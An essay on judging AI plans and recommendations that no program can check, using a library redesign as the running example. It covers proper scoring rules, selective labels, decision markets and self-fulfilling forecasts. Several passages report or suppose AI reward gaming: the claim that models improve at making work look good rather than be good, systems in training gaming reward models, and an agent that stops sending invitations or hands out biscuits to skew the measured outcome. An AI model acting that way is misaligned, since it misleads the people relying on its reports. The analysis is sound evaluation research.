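# Judging AI recommendations, plans and designs that no program can check

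## Tasks with and without a computational check

AI systems write computer code and mathematical proofs, and they also write business plans, policy advice, research proposals and building designs. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a proof written in a formal language. A computational check is a test like these, which a program can run on an output immediately. The other outputs have no such check. For example, nobody has a program that can test whether a hospital should merge two wards or a company should enter a new market.

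People who have to judge AI outputs that no program can check rely mostly on two methods. Deferred scoring means recording an output now and grading it later against an observed outcome. Convergence means asking several evaluators to work independently and seeing whether they agree. An evaluator here is any person or AI model that grades, ranks or compares outputs. Both methods work well on some questions and badly on others, so it helps to sort the questions first.

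### One plan, four kinds of question

Suppose a town council asks an AI system for a plan to redesign the public library. The system returns thirty pages with floor drawings, a budget, a review of research, a forecast and a set of recommendations. The council cannot judge whether the plan is good in a single step.

A spreadsheet can check that the budget's forty lines add up to its total, and a program can check that every doorway in the drawings meets the legal minimum width. These parts are *checkable by computation*. The budget check covers less than it seems to, because a budget can add up and still include a price for the roof that no builder will accept.

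The plan also includes a prediction that visits will rise by 10% in the first year. No program can check this today, but the counter at the door can in a year's time, provided the council has written down which visits count and what baseline to use. This part is *checkable by a later outcome*. Outcomes can also help test work that is hard to grade directly. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, gives the example of a document on company culture, whose effect may show up in profit. It also warns that the most direct feedback can be the most dangerous, as when a drug's failure is discovered through a patient's death.

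The research review contains the sentence "open-plan layouts increase borrowing", but the study behind it looked at three university libraries. The study does not support the sentence as it stands, and that answer does not depend on what anybody in the town likes. No unit test can check this, and next year's events in the library won't settle it, since borrowing there could rise or fall for other reasons. Somebody who understands the study has to read it, so this part is *settled by competent judgement about a fact*. The education nonprofit Character Lab describes such questions as ones where nobody knows the correct answer for certain, but people can reasonably expect that one exists and that qualified judges will differ only within limits. An AI model can read the study too, but its verdict is one more evaluator's judgement, with no special standing.

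The plan puts a social space with a café on the ground floor and moves the quiet study rooms into a smaller area upstairs. Residents who know the costs, noise levels and forecasts can still disagree about this, and no measurement would show that either side is mistaken. Their disagreement is legitimate, meaning that it remains even when no evaluator has made a factual or reasoning mistake. Distinguishing it from ordinary error requires separate tests. The task is *intersubjective*, which means that its standard of quality is the shared judgement of a group, and no further fact could overrule that judgement. People can still get such a question wrong by misreading the group, as a consultant would by reporting that the town wants a café when nearly all the residents want silence.

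Real outputs usually mix these kinds, often in one sentence, such as "the new layout will serve the town better, as the rise in visits will show". If visits rise by 10% because people come in for coffee, the prediction was right. But whether the town has a better library depends on how a ten-minute visit for coffee weighs against a student's lost afternoon of study, which the door counter doesn't measure. Choosing visits as the measure already favoured one kind of user. A council that gives the whole plan seven out of ten combines arithmetic, forecasting, scholarship and values in one number, and it would learn more from grading the parts separately.

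### Reliable and wrong

In measurement theory, an evaluator can fall short in reliability or validity. Reliability is how closely evaluators agree with each other, or with themselves on a second occasion. Validity is how closely a score tracks the quality that people want it to measure. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, random errors lower reliability by making results inconsistent from one round to the next, while systematic errors damage validity by pushing results in a consistent direction.

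Evaluators can agree completely and still be wrong. For example, three evaluators read four claims from the library plan and decide whether the evidence supports each one, but all three tend to trust longer, more detailed claims.

| Claim | Length | Does the evidence support it? | Verdict of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | long | yes | pass |
| B | long | no | pass |
| C | short | yes | fail |
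| D | short | no | fail |

The three evaluators agree on every claim and give the same verdicts when the council asks again a week later, so their reliability is perfect. But they are wrong about B and C, so they get two of the four claims right, as many as coin tosses would on average. The correlation between their verdicts and the truth is zero. Adding a fourth evaluator with the same habit would make the agreement look more impressive without making the verdicts more accurate.

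Reliability still matters, because evaluators who constantly contradict one another cannot all be accurate. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on psychological research with language models, restates the psychometric rule that the correlation between a measure and what it should predict cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the highest observable correlation is $\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$. But the rule sets only an upper limit. In the table above, the reliability and the limit are both 1, but the actual correlation is 0.

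The forecast in the plan shows which of the two errors an evaluator can see in advance. Say three people predict that visits will rise by 8%, 10% and 12%, and the rise turns out to be 4%. They overshot by 4, 6 and 8 points, and the average of the squared errors is $(16 + 36 + 64)/3 \approx 38.7$. *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein on scatter in human judgement, splits this mean squared error (MSE) in two:

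$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Bias is the average error, here 6 points, and contributes 36, more than nine tenths of the total. Noise is the scatter of the forecasts around their own average and contributes about 2.7. Hai-Jew's *Book review* (2023) quotes the book as saying that measuring noise requires several judgements of the same problem but no true value. The council could therefore have calculated the noise on the day the forecasts arrived, but it could not calculate the bias until the counter had run for a year.

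Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured a gap of this sort in seven AI judges, language models that grade text. The judges assessed whether scientific claims overreach their evidence, a question similar to the one about the university libraries. Some small edits to the claims altered only style or format, so a valid judge should keep its verdict. The share of these cases in which a judge did so is its invariance, $S$. Other edits changed how far the claim outran the evidence, so a valid judge should change its verdict. The share of these cases in which it did so is its sensitivity, $R$. Human annotators decided which edits belonged in the second group. With the judges set to comparable levels of invariance, they kept their verdicts in about 95% of the cases where they should have ($S = 0.945$), but changed them in only about 32% of the cases where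 they should have ($R = 0.319$).

Chen and colleagues prove that a high $S$ puts no limit on how low $R$ can be. For example, a judge that passes everything has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$. The seven judges reacted more often when an edit widened a claim, say from one river basin to all basins, than when it made the claim more emphatic, with a difference of 0.121 in sensitivity. They tended to let through edits such as changing "visits may rise" to "visits will rise substantially".

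Agreement with human labels is limited evidence that a judge evaluates answers well. In the same study, simple predictors that used only the surface form of paired answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections, so a judge could match those rates by relying on length and layout.

Sometimes an AI judge gives wrong results because it was asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a case from a system in which several AI agents work as a team. The study was meant to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but its AI judge flagged any incompatible statement. An agent that reported a teammate's error was therefore recorded as having hallucinated, or invented a falsehood, itself. Three capable judges reproduced the mistake when their labels went through the original scoring. A better judge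 would not have helped, because the question did not match what the study was meant to measure.

### Hard to check, or no fact to check

Most earlier attempts to sort tasks start from how hard an output is to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) points out that many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some tasks are harder to verify than to do. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

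Preparation can make checking easier, as when an examiner writes an answer key or a programmer writes tests. The council could do the same by requiring forty quiet seats, which a program can count in the drawings. Choosing the number forty is still as much a value choice as before, but the council makes it earlier.

Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees what good solutions are, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates tightly with quality, and solutions are easy to rank from best to worst. Wei calls the first of these "objective truth", which seems to conflate agreement with truth. Everyone in a field can agree and be wrong. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves until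 the work of Michelson and Morley, and then of Einstein, led them to abandon it. Everyone can also agree when there is no fact beyond the agreement itself, as when a whole town wants the café.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, use a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that Leike drew in 2024 in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Experts reliably agree on the answers to crisp tasks, which have clear criteria, but may reasonably disagree on fuzzy tasks, which don't. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because a task that looks crisp contains many judgement calls about details. Bowkis and colleagues then divide fuzzy tasks by how well people can supervise them. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because nobody can specify exactly what makes the answer correct, but people do it easily. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, human judgement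 is "systematically flawed", and they mainly worry that AI-written safety assessments will contain errors of this kind that nobody catches.

But judgement can only be systematically flawed if there is a right answer. The phrase therefore fits the misread study of university libraries but not the café, although the term "fuzzy" covers both.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. They watch whether a number goes up, use the experiments and mathematics of normal science, or, in "conceptual research", can only think about it. Carlsmith thinks conceptual research has the weakest record of consensus, and gives philosophy, futurism and some political debate as examples. These examples also differ in kind, because time will settle some futurist predictions, while much of politics concerns what people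 value.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein come closest to separating the two properties. They place judgement between matters of fact or computation and matters of taste, and they expect "bounded disagreement" in it. Some judgements are verifiable because an outcome eventually shows the error. For unverifiable ones, such as long-term forecasts and judgements about fictitious problems, they recommend evaluating the process of judgement. In a passage that Hai-Jew quotes, they also say that the error equation does not apply to evaluative judgements, because error depends on there being a true value. But their unverifiable category groups forecasts for 2080, which have a right answer that today's readers may not live to see, with judgements about invented cases, which have no outcome.

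Difficulty and the absence of a fact are separate properties, and all four combinations occur:

| | A fact settles it | No further fact settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to judge | Does the budget add up? | Which of two posters suits a reading group of ten? |
| Hard to judge | Does a new diet improve health over twenty years? | Should a divided town have quiet rooms or social space? |

On a hard factual question, more time, better tools or a more expert evaluator should bring verdicts closer to the truth. On the café, expertise can clear up misunderstandings about cost and noise, but after that there is no correct answer for the verdicts to approach. An average of the residents' scores may describe a library that none of them wants. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and excuse a factual error, such as the misread study, as "a matter of opinion".

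### What developers can score, they can train

Verification matters for AI because developers train systems on whatever they can score. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many answers, a scorer grades them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A way to verify answers is therefore also a way to train. Wei concludes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and calls this "verifier's law". Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the inference somewhat, because it leaves few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

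The same selection affects what people believe about AI. *benchmarking real work*, a post from May 2026, argues that benchmarks overstate models' ability because the tasks they favour also make good training material. Its evidence is anecdotal, an impression that models do worse on tasks people grade by hand.

Where no computational check exists, developers use a proxy that they can measure early in place of the outcome that matters. A common proxy is a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict which answers people will like. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called the reward model a "vibe check" and noted that a system in training quickly learns to game it.

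According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), AI systems seemed to be improving faster at making hard-to-check work look good than at making it good. The essay attributes this mainly to how developers grade such work in training. The evidence is largely one researcher's experience with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on unusually difficult tasks. The essay gives roughly 70% odds that these specific faults will shrink greatly within a year, but predicts that similar faults will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and programs cannot help.

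In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reports that Anthropic researched hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 but made little progress on them. It made much more progress in areas where researchers had found something to measure. For areas without such a measure, Leike suggests writing a rubric, optimising against it and refining it until systems can no longer easily exploit it. For a library plan, for example, the rubric's writer would have to decide how many points a quiet room is worth.

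## Scoring recommendations against later outcomes

Deferred scoring works well for forecasts, using formulas that date from 1950. Recommendations are much harder to score, mainly because the council can follow only one of them.

### Fixing the terms in advance

The library plan predicts that visits will rise by 10% in the first year. To score this fairly, the council has to settle most of the details before the year begins:

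1. Freeze the output. The council stores the exact wording, with a date, somewhere nobody can edit it.
2. Name the outcome. "Visits" might mean entries through the main door, with a class of thirty counting as thirty.
3. Name the date and the comparison. The council could compare the first full year after reopening with the last full year before the work. If visits are rising all over the county, it should also look at neighbouring libraries.
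4. Choose the scoring rule, and decide what to do if the counter breaks.
5. Wait, observe, and score every stored prediction, including the ones people would rather forget.

*From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) applies this discipline to business strategy. In the RouteCast system, language models propose routes a start-up could take, and fixed code ranks them. Manchuliantsau froze the scores before joining them to the outcomes and recorded a hash of each score file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.

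The same paper distinguishes three meanings of a "good" score. Good ranking means that later successes scored above later failures. Good calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Good decision utility means that people who act on the scores do better than they otherwise would have. A forecaster who gives every future success a 20% chance and every future failure a 10% chance ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated.

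Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often use old cases and hide what happened. But an AI model may have read about the outcomes in its training data. Manchuliantsau tested this on start-ups from 2012 to 2014, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). An AI judge reached 0.678 without the companies' names and other obvious clues, and 0.761 when it could see which companies they were. The difference is consistent with the judge recognising some of the companies, but with 21 cases it could easily be chance. Removing names may not prevent recognition, because a distinctive product can also identify a company.

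The system under test also must not have access to the answers. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of real-world research problems that fixes a success criterion for each problem before any AI system starts work. The system is given the criterion but cannot access the data or detailed formulas that will be used to grade it. If a check finds that answers have leaked, the attempt is disqualified, because a system could still gain from cheating if the only penalty were a lower score.

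### Scoring a forecast

One forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that visits will rise, and another gives 0.6. Let $p$ be the forecast and let $y$ be 1 if visits rise and 0 if they don't. The two most common scores are

$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{logarithmic} = -\ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$$

Lower is better for both.

| Forecast of a rise | Brier, if visits rise | Brier, if they don't | Logarithmic, if visits rise | Logarithmic, if they don't |
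|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Visits rise, so the bolder forecaster wins on both scores, with a Brier score of 0.04 against 0.16. If visits had not risen, the more cautious forecaster would have won.

A forecaster who knows about the scoring might try to do better by exaggerating. Both scores prevent this because they are *strictly proper*. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the term, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe, and any other report does worse. For the Brier score, a line of algebra is enough to show this. If a forecaster believes that the chance of a rise is $q$ but reports $p$, the expected score is

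$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second term is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 therefore expects a score of 0.24 for reporting 0.6, 0.28 for reporting 0.8 and 0.40 for reporting 1.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the council scored each forecast by its distance from the outcome, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 would expect a score of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.40 for reporting 1, so the council would reward people for overstating their confidence.

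The choice of proper score also matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose an event happens nine times out of ten, and one forecaster always gives it a probability of 0.99 while another always gives it 0.75. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.098 against 0.113, but the second has the better logarithmic score, 0.40 against 0.47, because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes far more. A forecast of zero for something that then happens scores 1 on the Brier score and infinity on the logarithmic one. A council that mostly fears confident mistakes may prefer the logarithmic score, and it should choose before it sees the results.

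A score also needs something to stand against. Weather forecasters compare theirs with the base rate, meaning a forecast that always gives the event's long-run frequency. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses the Brier skill score for this:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{average Brier score}}{b(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the base rate. An average Brier score of 0.16 sounds respectable. If visits rise at half of all refurbished libraries, it gives a skill of $1 - 0.16/0.25 = 0.36$. If they rise at 90% of them, the skill is $1 - 0.16/0.09 \approx -0.78$, and the council would have done better to ignore the forecaster and quote the base rate.

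Researchers already grade AI forecasts this way. Prophet Arena, the benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), averages each language model's Brier score over many events.

### Only one option gets tried

If the council builds the café, it will find out how the café does, but not how the library would have done that year with quiet rooms on the ground floor instead. Even a very good year leaves the recommendation in doubt, because the library might have done better with quiet rooms.

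Where people make many similar decisions, researchers call this gap the *selective labels* problem. The labels are the recorded outcomes, and earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be recorded. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed which was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, but there were no such records when the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved. The same problem arises with bail, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

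In an invented example, loan officers approve 700 of 1,000 applications. The AI system would have approved 600 of those 700, and 30 of the 600 defaulted. It would also have approved 100 people whom the officers refused, so there is no record of whether they would have repaid. If all 100 had repaid, the system's default rate would be 30 in 700, or about 4%. If all had defaulted, it would be 130 in 700, or about 19%. The records are consistent with any rate in that range.

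*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for estimating the missing outcomes from the records of similar applicants who did get loans. Among cases with the same recorded facts, whether an outcome was observed must be unrelated to what the outcome was. Every kind of case must also have had some chance of being observed. The first condition can fail if the officers refused those 100 people because of something that was not in the file, and the analyst may then have to settle for a range of estimates.

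Conditional forecasts ("if the council builds the café, visits will rise") don't solve the problem either. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a health measure that works but is politically feasible only when many people are already dying. An accurate forecaster would predict higher mortality with the measure than without it, so anyone who read the forecast as advice would reject a measure that saves lives.

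#### Choosing by lot

Randomisation makes both conditions true by design. If a lottery decides which option each case gets, no hidden factor can influence both the choice and the result. The options can have unequal odds, as long as someone records them.

A hypothetical county has 200 branch libraries, 100 large and 100 small. An AI system recommends cafés for the large ones only. The county mostly agrees, so it assigns cafés by lottery, giving each large branch a 90% chance and each small branch a 10% chance. Cafés raise visits at 72 of the 90 large branches that get one and at 2 of the 10 small ones. The overall success rate is 74%, but that rate is a poor guide to how cafés do in general, because 90 of the 100 cafés went to large branches.

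*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by dividing each result by the chance that the case had of getting that option:

$$\text{estimated successes} = \frac{72}{0.9} + \frac{2}{0.1} = 80 + 20 = 100$$

If all 200 branches had cafés, visits would therefore rise at about half of them. The same calculation supports the recommendation's choice of where to put cafés, since visits would rise at 80% of large branches and 20% of small ones. To judge whether cafés beat the alternative, the county would repeat the calculation for the branches without cafés.

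The method has two weaknesses. Each success at a small branch counts as ten, so a third success there by luck would raise the overall estimate from 50% to 55%. And if small branches had no chance of getting a café, there would be no results from them to weight.

#### Randomising the advice

A court or hospital that is unwilling to decide cases at random can often still randomise whether the human decision-maker sees the AI recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that this is enough to compare decisions made with and without the recommendation, even though many outcomes are never observed.

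An example shows the arithmetic behind their result. Suppose loan applicants are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, and officers get AI advice for only one group. They approve 700 applicants in each. Without advice, 70 of the approved borrowers default, and with advice, 56 do. Officers also make mistakes by refusing people who would have repaid. Nobody can count those mistakes directly, but because the split is random, each group should contain about the same number of people, $N$, who would default if approved. Without advice, officers refuse $N - 70$ of them, so the other $370 - N$ people they refuse would have repaid. With advice, they refuse $356 - N$ people who would have repaid. Total mistakes are therefore $440 - N$ without advice and $412 - N$ with it. $N$ cancels out of the difference, so the advice prevents about 28 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, although the total number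 of mistakes in each group is unknown.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk-assessment tool recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge saw its recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases but not in another 943. The judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and about 76% after seeing it. The advice changed some decisions but did not significantly improve them. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge on two of the three outcomes, missed court dates and new violent crime, and it tended to recommend cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but the paper dates from 2024 and the model is now several generations old.

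The proof assumes that the advice affects outcomes only through the decision. If the judge told defendants that a computer had rated them dangerous, and they behaved differently as a result, the comparison would not be valid.

The total also involves a value judgement. My loan arithmetic would be a poor guide if one mistake mattered more than the other, and D'Amour observes that they hurt different people, the lender in a default and the applicant in a wrongful refusal. Somebody has to decide how many refusals of good borrowers are as bad as one default before the totals mean anything.

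Randomising the advice tests how people use it as well as whether it is right. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants each made 25 hiring decisions with recommendations from a randomly assigned algorithm. They did better when the recommendations were designed to complement their own information than when they were optimised for the hiring decision itself, so the most accurate recommendations are not always the most useful.

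### When the advice decides what gets scored

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cannot influence events gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. This may not hold for an adviser, because its forecasts help determine which option the council tries, and the council can score only the forecast for that option.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a form in which traders forecast the outcome of each possible action in a separate market, and a decision rule picks an action based on the forecasts. Hanson suggested cancelling the markets for actions that nobody took, but Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this can reward traders for lying.

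*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's current forecast is a $2/3$ chance of profit for solar and a $2/5$ chance for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only $1/3$. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast.

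If the expert is honest, the company picks wind. The expert did not improve the wind forecast, and the company cancels the solar market, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company picks solar, and the expert earns an expected $2/9$ for correcting the solar forecast. So the expert earns more by lying, and the company ends up with the option that the expert thinks is worse.

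#### Giving every option a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that the market can restore honesty only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The market then divides each score by the probability that the company would choose the action it took, just as the county did with its cafés. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and the rarely marked ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

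In the energy example, the company could take the best-looking action 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. An honest expert now has a 5% chance of getting paid for the solar correction, but the payment is twenty times as large, so the expected gain is $2/9$ again. The liar also expects to gain $2/9$ from solar, but there is a 5% chance that the company picks wind and exposes the false forecast. The penalty is also twenty times as large, so the expected loss is $8/25$. Overall, the liar now expects to lose about 0.10, while the honest expert expects to gain about 0.22.

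The company must follow the random draw even when it selects an option the company believes is wrong. It can make this as rare as it likes, but an option with a 1% chance of being selected needs its score multiplied by a hundred. This may be acceptable when choosing between website layouts, but few towns would agree to build the library design they thought was worse in order to give their consultants a reason to be honest.

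#### Giving the adviser a share

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, assume the opposite, that the client always follows the recommendation. The client sees one outcome and must pay the adviser based on that outcome and the adviser's forecast of it.

Giving the forecast a Brier score encourages advisers to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. Suppose the café has a 60% chance of raising visits, and closing on Saturdays is certain to reduce them. An honest adviser recommends the café, forecasts 0.6 and expects a Brier score of 0.24. An adviser who recommends closing on Saturdays and forecasts 0 gets a perfect score of 0.

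Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment rule that never rewards a bad recommendation can give the adviser a strict reason to be honest about only one feature of the forecast, the expected value of following the advice. It cannot also reward honesty about other features, such as how risky the option is.

The rules that work amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. Each share pays more the better the project turns out, so the adviser gains most when the best option is chosen. Selling the shares at rising prices can also reveal what the adviser expects. If the first share costs $1, the second $2 and so on, an adviser who thinks each share will pay $40 buys about forty of them. When there are several advisers, none of them can be allowed to bet against the project, because an adviser who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a project that will fail.

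For an AI system, the equivalent of a share in the outcome is a training score that rises with the value of the result. Such a score requires a way to measure that value. A firm can use its profits, but the library has no such number until the town decides how to weigh coffee against quiet study.

### Good decisions with bad results

A recommendation with a 70% chance of success fails 30% of the time. When it does, people tend to think it was a bad recommendation. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*, and Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with medical decisions. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people and a preregistered plan in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Participants again rated the same decisions more favourably when the results were good.

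Results carry some information about the quality of a decision, because a surprising failure may expose a risk that the adviser should have noticed. But in these experiments the raters already knew what the decision-maker had known, so the outcome should not have changed their ratings.

The simplest protection is to grade the reasoning before the outcome is known, or to use graders who don't know it. Wang and colleagues take the second approach with AI systems. Their process score covers six abilities, including considering alternatives and correcting errors, and the grader sees a record of what the system did but not the result or the system's name. This keeps luck out of the grade, but the grade again depends on an evaluator's fallible judgement.

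Some faults are easier to establish because they don't depend on the outcome. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) checks AI investment advice before the return is known, and treats admissibility (whether an investor could properly carry out the advice) separately from profit. A recommendation to spend more money than the client has is faulty even if the shares later double. In the paper's tests of leading models, most failures were calculation errors rather than errors of judgement, and a fixed program could remove them.

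#### How many outcomes it takes

Luck averages out over many cases, but the number needed is larger than most people expect. Say the council's own ideas succeed 50% of the time, and it wants to know whether an AI system's recommendations succeed 60% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of cases in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24+0.25)}{0.1^2} \approx 384$$

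The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A slightly more precise version of the formula gives 388, so the council needs roughly 390 cases of each kind. To tell 55% from 50%, it would need about 1,560 of each. If the AI system succeeded 80% of the time, around 40 of each would be enough.

Few organisations make 780 comparable strategic decisions. The RouteCast pilot had 21 usable cases, of which 6 were successes. Its ranking reached an AUC of 0.756, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.471 to 0.980, so the data are consistent with anything from a ranking slightly worse than chance to a nearly perfect one. Manchuliantsau therefore presents the pilot as a test of whether the procedure can be run honestly, and does not claim that the forecasts work.

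Evaluators can learn more from fewer cases by measuring the change in visits instead of recording a yes or no. Councils can also pool their results. Several forecasters can answer the same questions, so that an unusually hard question counts against all of them. This helps less with recommendations, because only one architect's plan for rebuilding a library can be carried out.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

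Publishing a forecast can make it come true. If the council reads that visits will probably fall, it may cut the opening hours, which then causes visits to fall. Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong, as when a warning of long queues keeps people at home. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of voters who react to election predictions, and notes that researchers call forecasts with such effects *performative*.

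A proper score can make this worse. Suppose that if a forecaster gives a 0.9 chance that library visits will rise, the council hires staff and the chance really becomes 0.9. If the forecaster says 0.02, the council cuts hours and the chance becomes 0.02. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for the first and about 0.02 for the second. The forecaster therefore gets a better score from the forecast that leads the council to cut hours.

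Sealing the forecast until the year is over prevents this, but then the council can't use it to make the decision. The council could instead seal a random selection of its forecasts and act on the rest. The sealed ones would show how well the forecaster predicts events it cannot affect, and comparing the two groups would show the effect of publishing a forecast.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes another remedy, which is to have two or more predictors compete for zero-sum scores, so that whatever one gains, the others lose. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the council towards an easily predicted failure, because its rivals can predict that failure just as easily. The council takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any predictor. The paper proves that in equilibrium, when no predictor can gain by changing its own report, this selects the best action without a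 lottery, which avoids the obstacle that Othman and Sandholm found. The proof covers predictors whose only incentive is the score, so I would not rely on it for two copies of one model that share some other goal.

#### Advisers with other ways to win

An adviser may also want a particular decision for reasons outside the score. A consultant who will get the contract for the café has a motive to overstate its prospects. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, suggests compensating such advisers for what they lose when their honest forecast leads to a decision they dislike. If the contract is worth £5,000, the consultant receives £5,000 when the council decides against the café because of the forecast, and so gains nothing by distorting it. However, the council has to know what the contract is worth, and the consultant has a motive to exaggerate that too. Chen,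 Kash and colleagues also point out that Boutilier's model covers only outcomes that the decision doesn't affect, such as next year's population. It doesn't cover visits to the café, because the decision affects them.

Other advisers can affect the result directly. An AI agent that forecasts library visits might also run the mailing list, and could predict a fall and then stop sending invitations to make the forecast come true. Chen, Kash and colleagues cite 2009 work by Shi and others on scoring rules under which experts gain only from actions that help the client. Giving the agent a share in the outcome has a similar effect, since it would then lose by driving visitors away.

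But a share gives the agent a reason to inflate the count. It could offer people a free biscuit to walk in and out. The council can reduce this risk by keeping the door counter out of the agent's control and checking a second measure, such as loans per visitor. Using separate systems for the forecast and the mailing list is safer still.

### Outcomes that come late or only once

Some outcomes, such as whether a new library lasts its expected fifty years, arrive too late to affect the decision. Others stay private, as when a company never reveals why it dropped a product, or are cut short because somebody cancels the project. The council should decide in advance how to treat such cases. If it leaves out cancelled projects without saying so, and most of them were failing, its advisers will look better than they are.

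One response is to score the steps of the plan instead of waiting for the final outcome. RouteCast breaks each strategy into a chain of steps, each with a threshold for success, a condition for giving up and, where possible, a date. The café plan might depend on a builder accepting the price, then a café operator signing a lease, then visitors coming. Within months, the council can score a forecast of whether the lease will be signed.

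Manchuliantsau also offers a rule of thumb for choosing which step to test first: multiply the uncertainty about each step by how much depends on it, and start with the largest product. Suppose the builder's price has an uncertainty of 0.1 with £100,000 depending on it, and finding an operator has an uncertainty of 0.4 with £80,000 depending on it. The products are 10,000 and 32,000, so under this rule the council should look for an operator before it negotiates with builders. Nobody has yet shown that the rule improves decisions.

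Breaking strategies into steps did not clearly improve the pilot's rankings. The stepwise score's AUC was 0.144 lower than the original score's, but the confidence interval ran from −0.471 to 0.176, so either score could be better. One difficulty was that the stepwise calculation depended mostly on a rough guess at the value of final success, which limits how much careful forecasts of each step can help.

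Another response is to measure a proxy that is available sooner. Wang and colleagues, for example, use laboratory results in place of a treatment's eventual benefit to patients. A proxy needs evidence that it predicts the later outcome, and someone must have waited for that outcome at least once to get this evidence. Some markets pay forecasters without observing any outcome, by comparing their reports with those of better-informed participants, but this method relies on strong assumptions about what the participants know.

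A one-off decision gives only one result, but the council can score the adviser over many different decisions of this kind. The scores would show how far to trust the next recommendation, not whether this one was right. Scoring is difficult with AI systems because the developer will probably have replaced the model by the time a two-year outcome is known. The council could put the old questions to the new model, but its training data may include how the library turned out.

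## What later outcomes showed about first impressions

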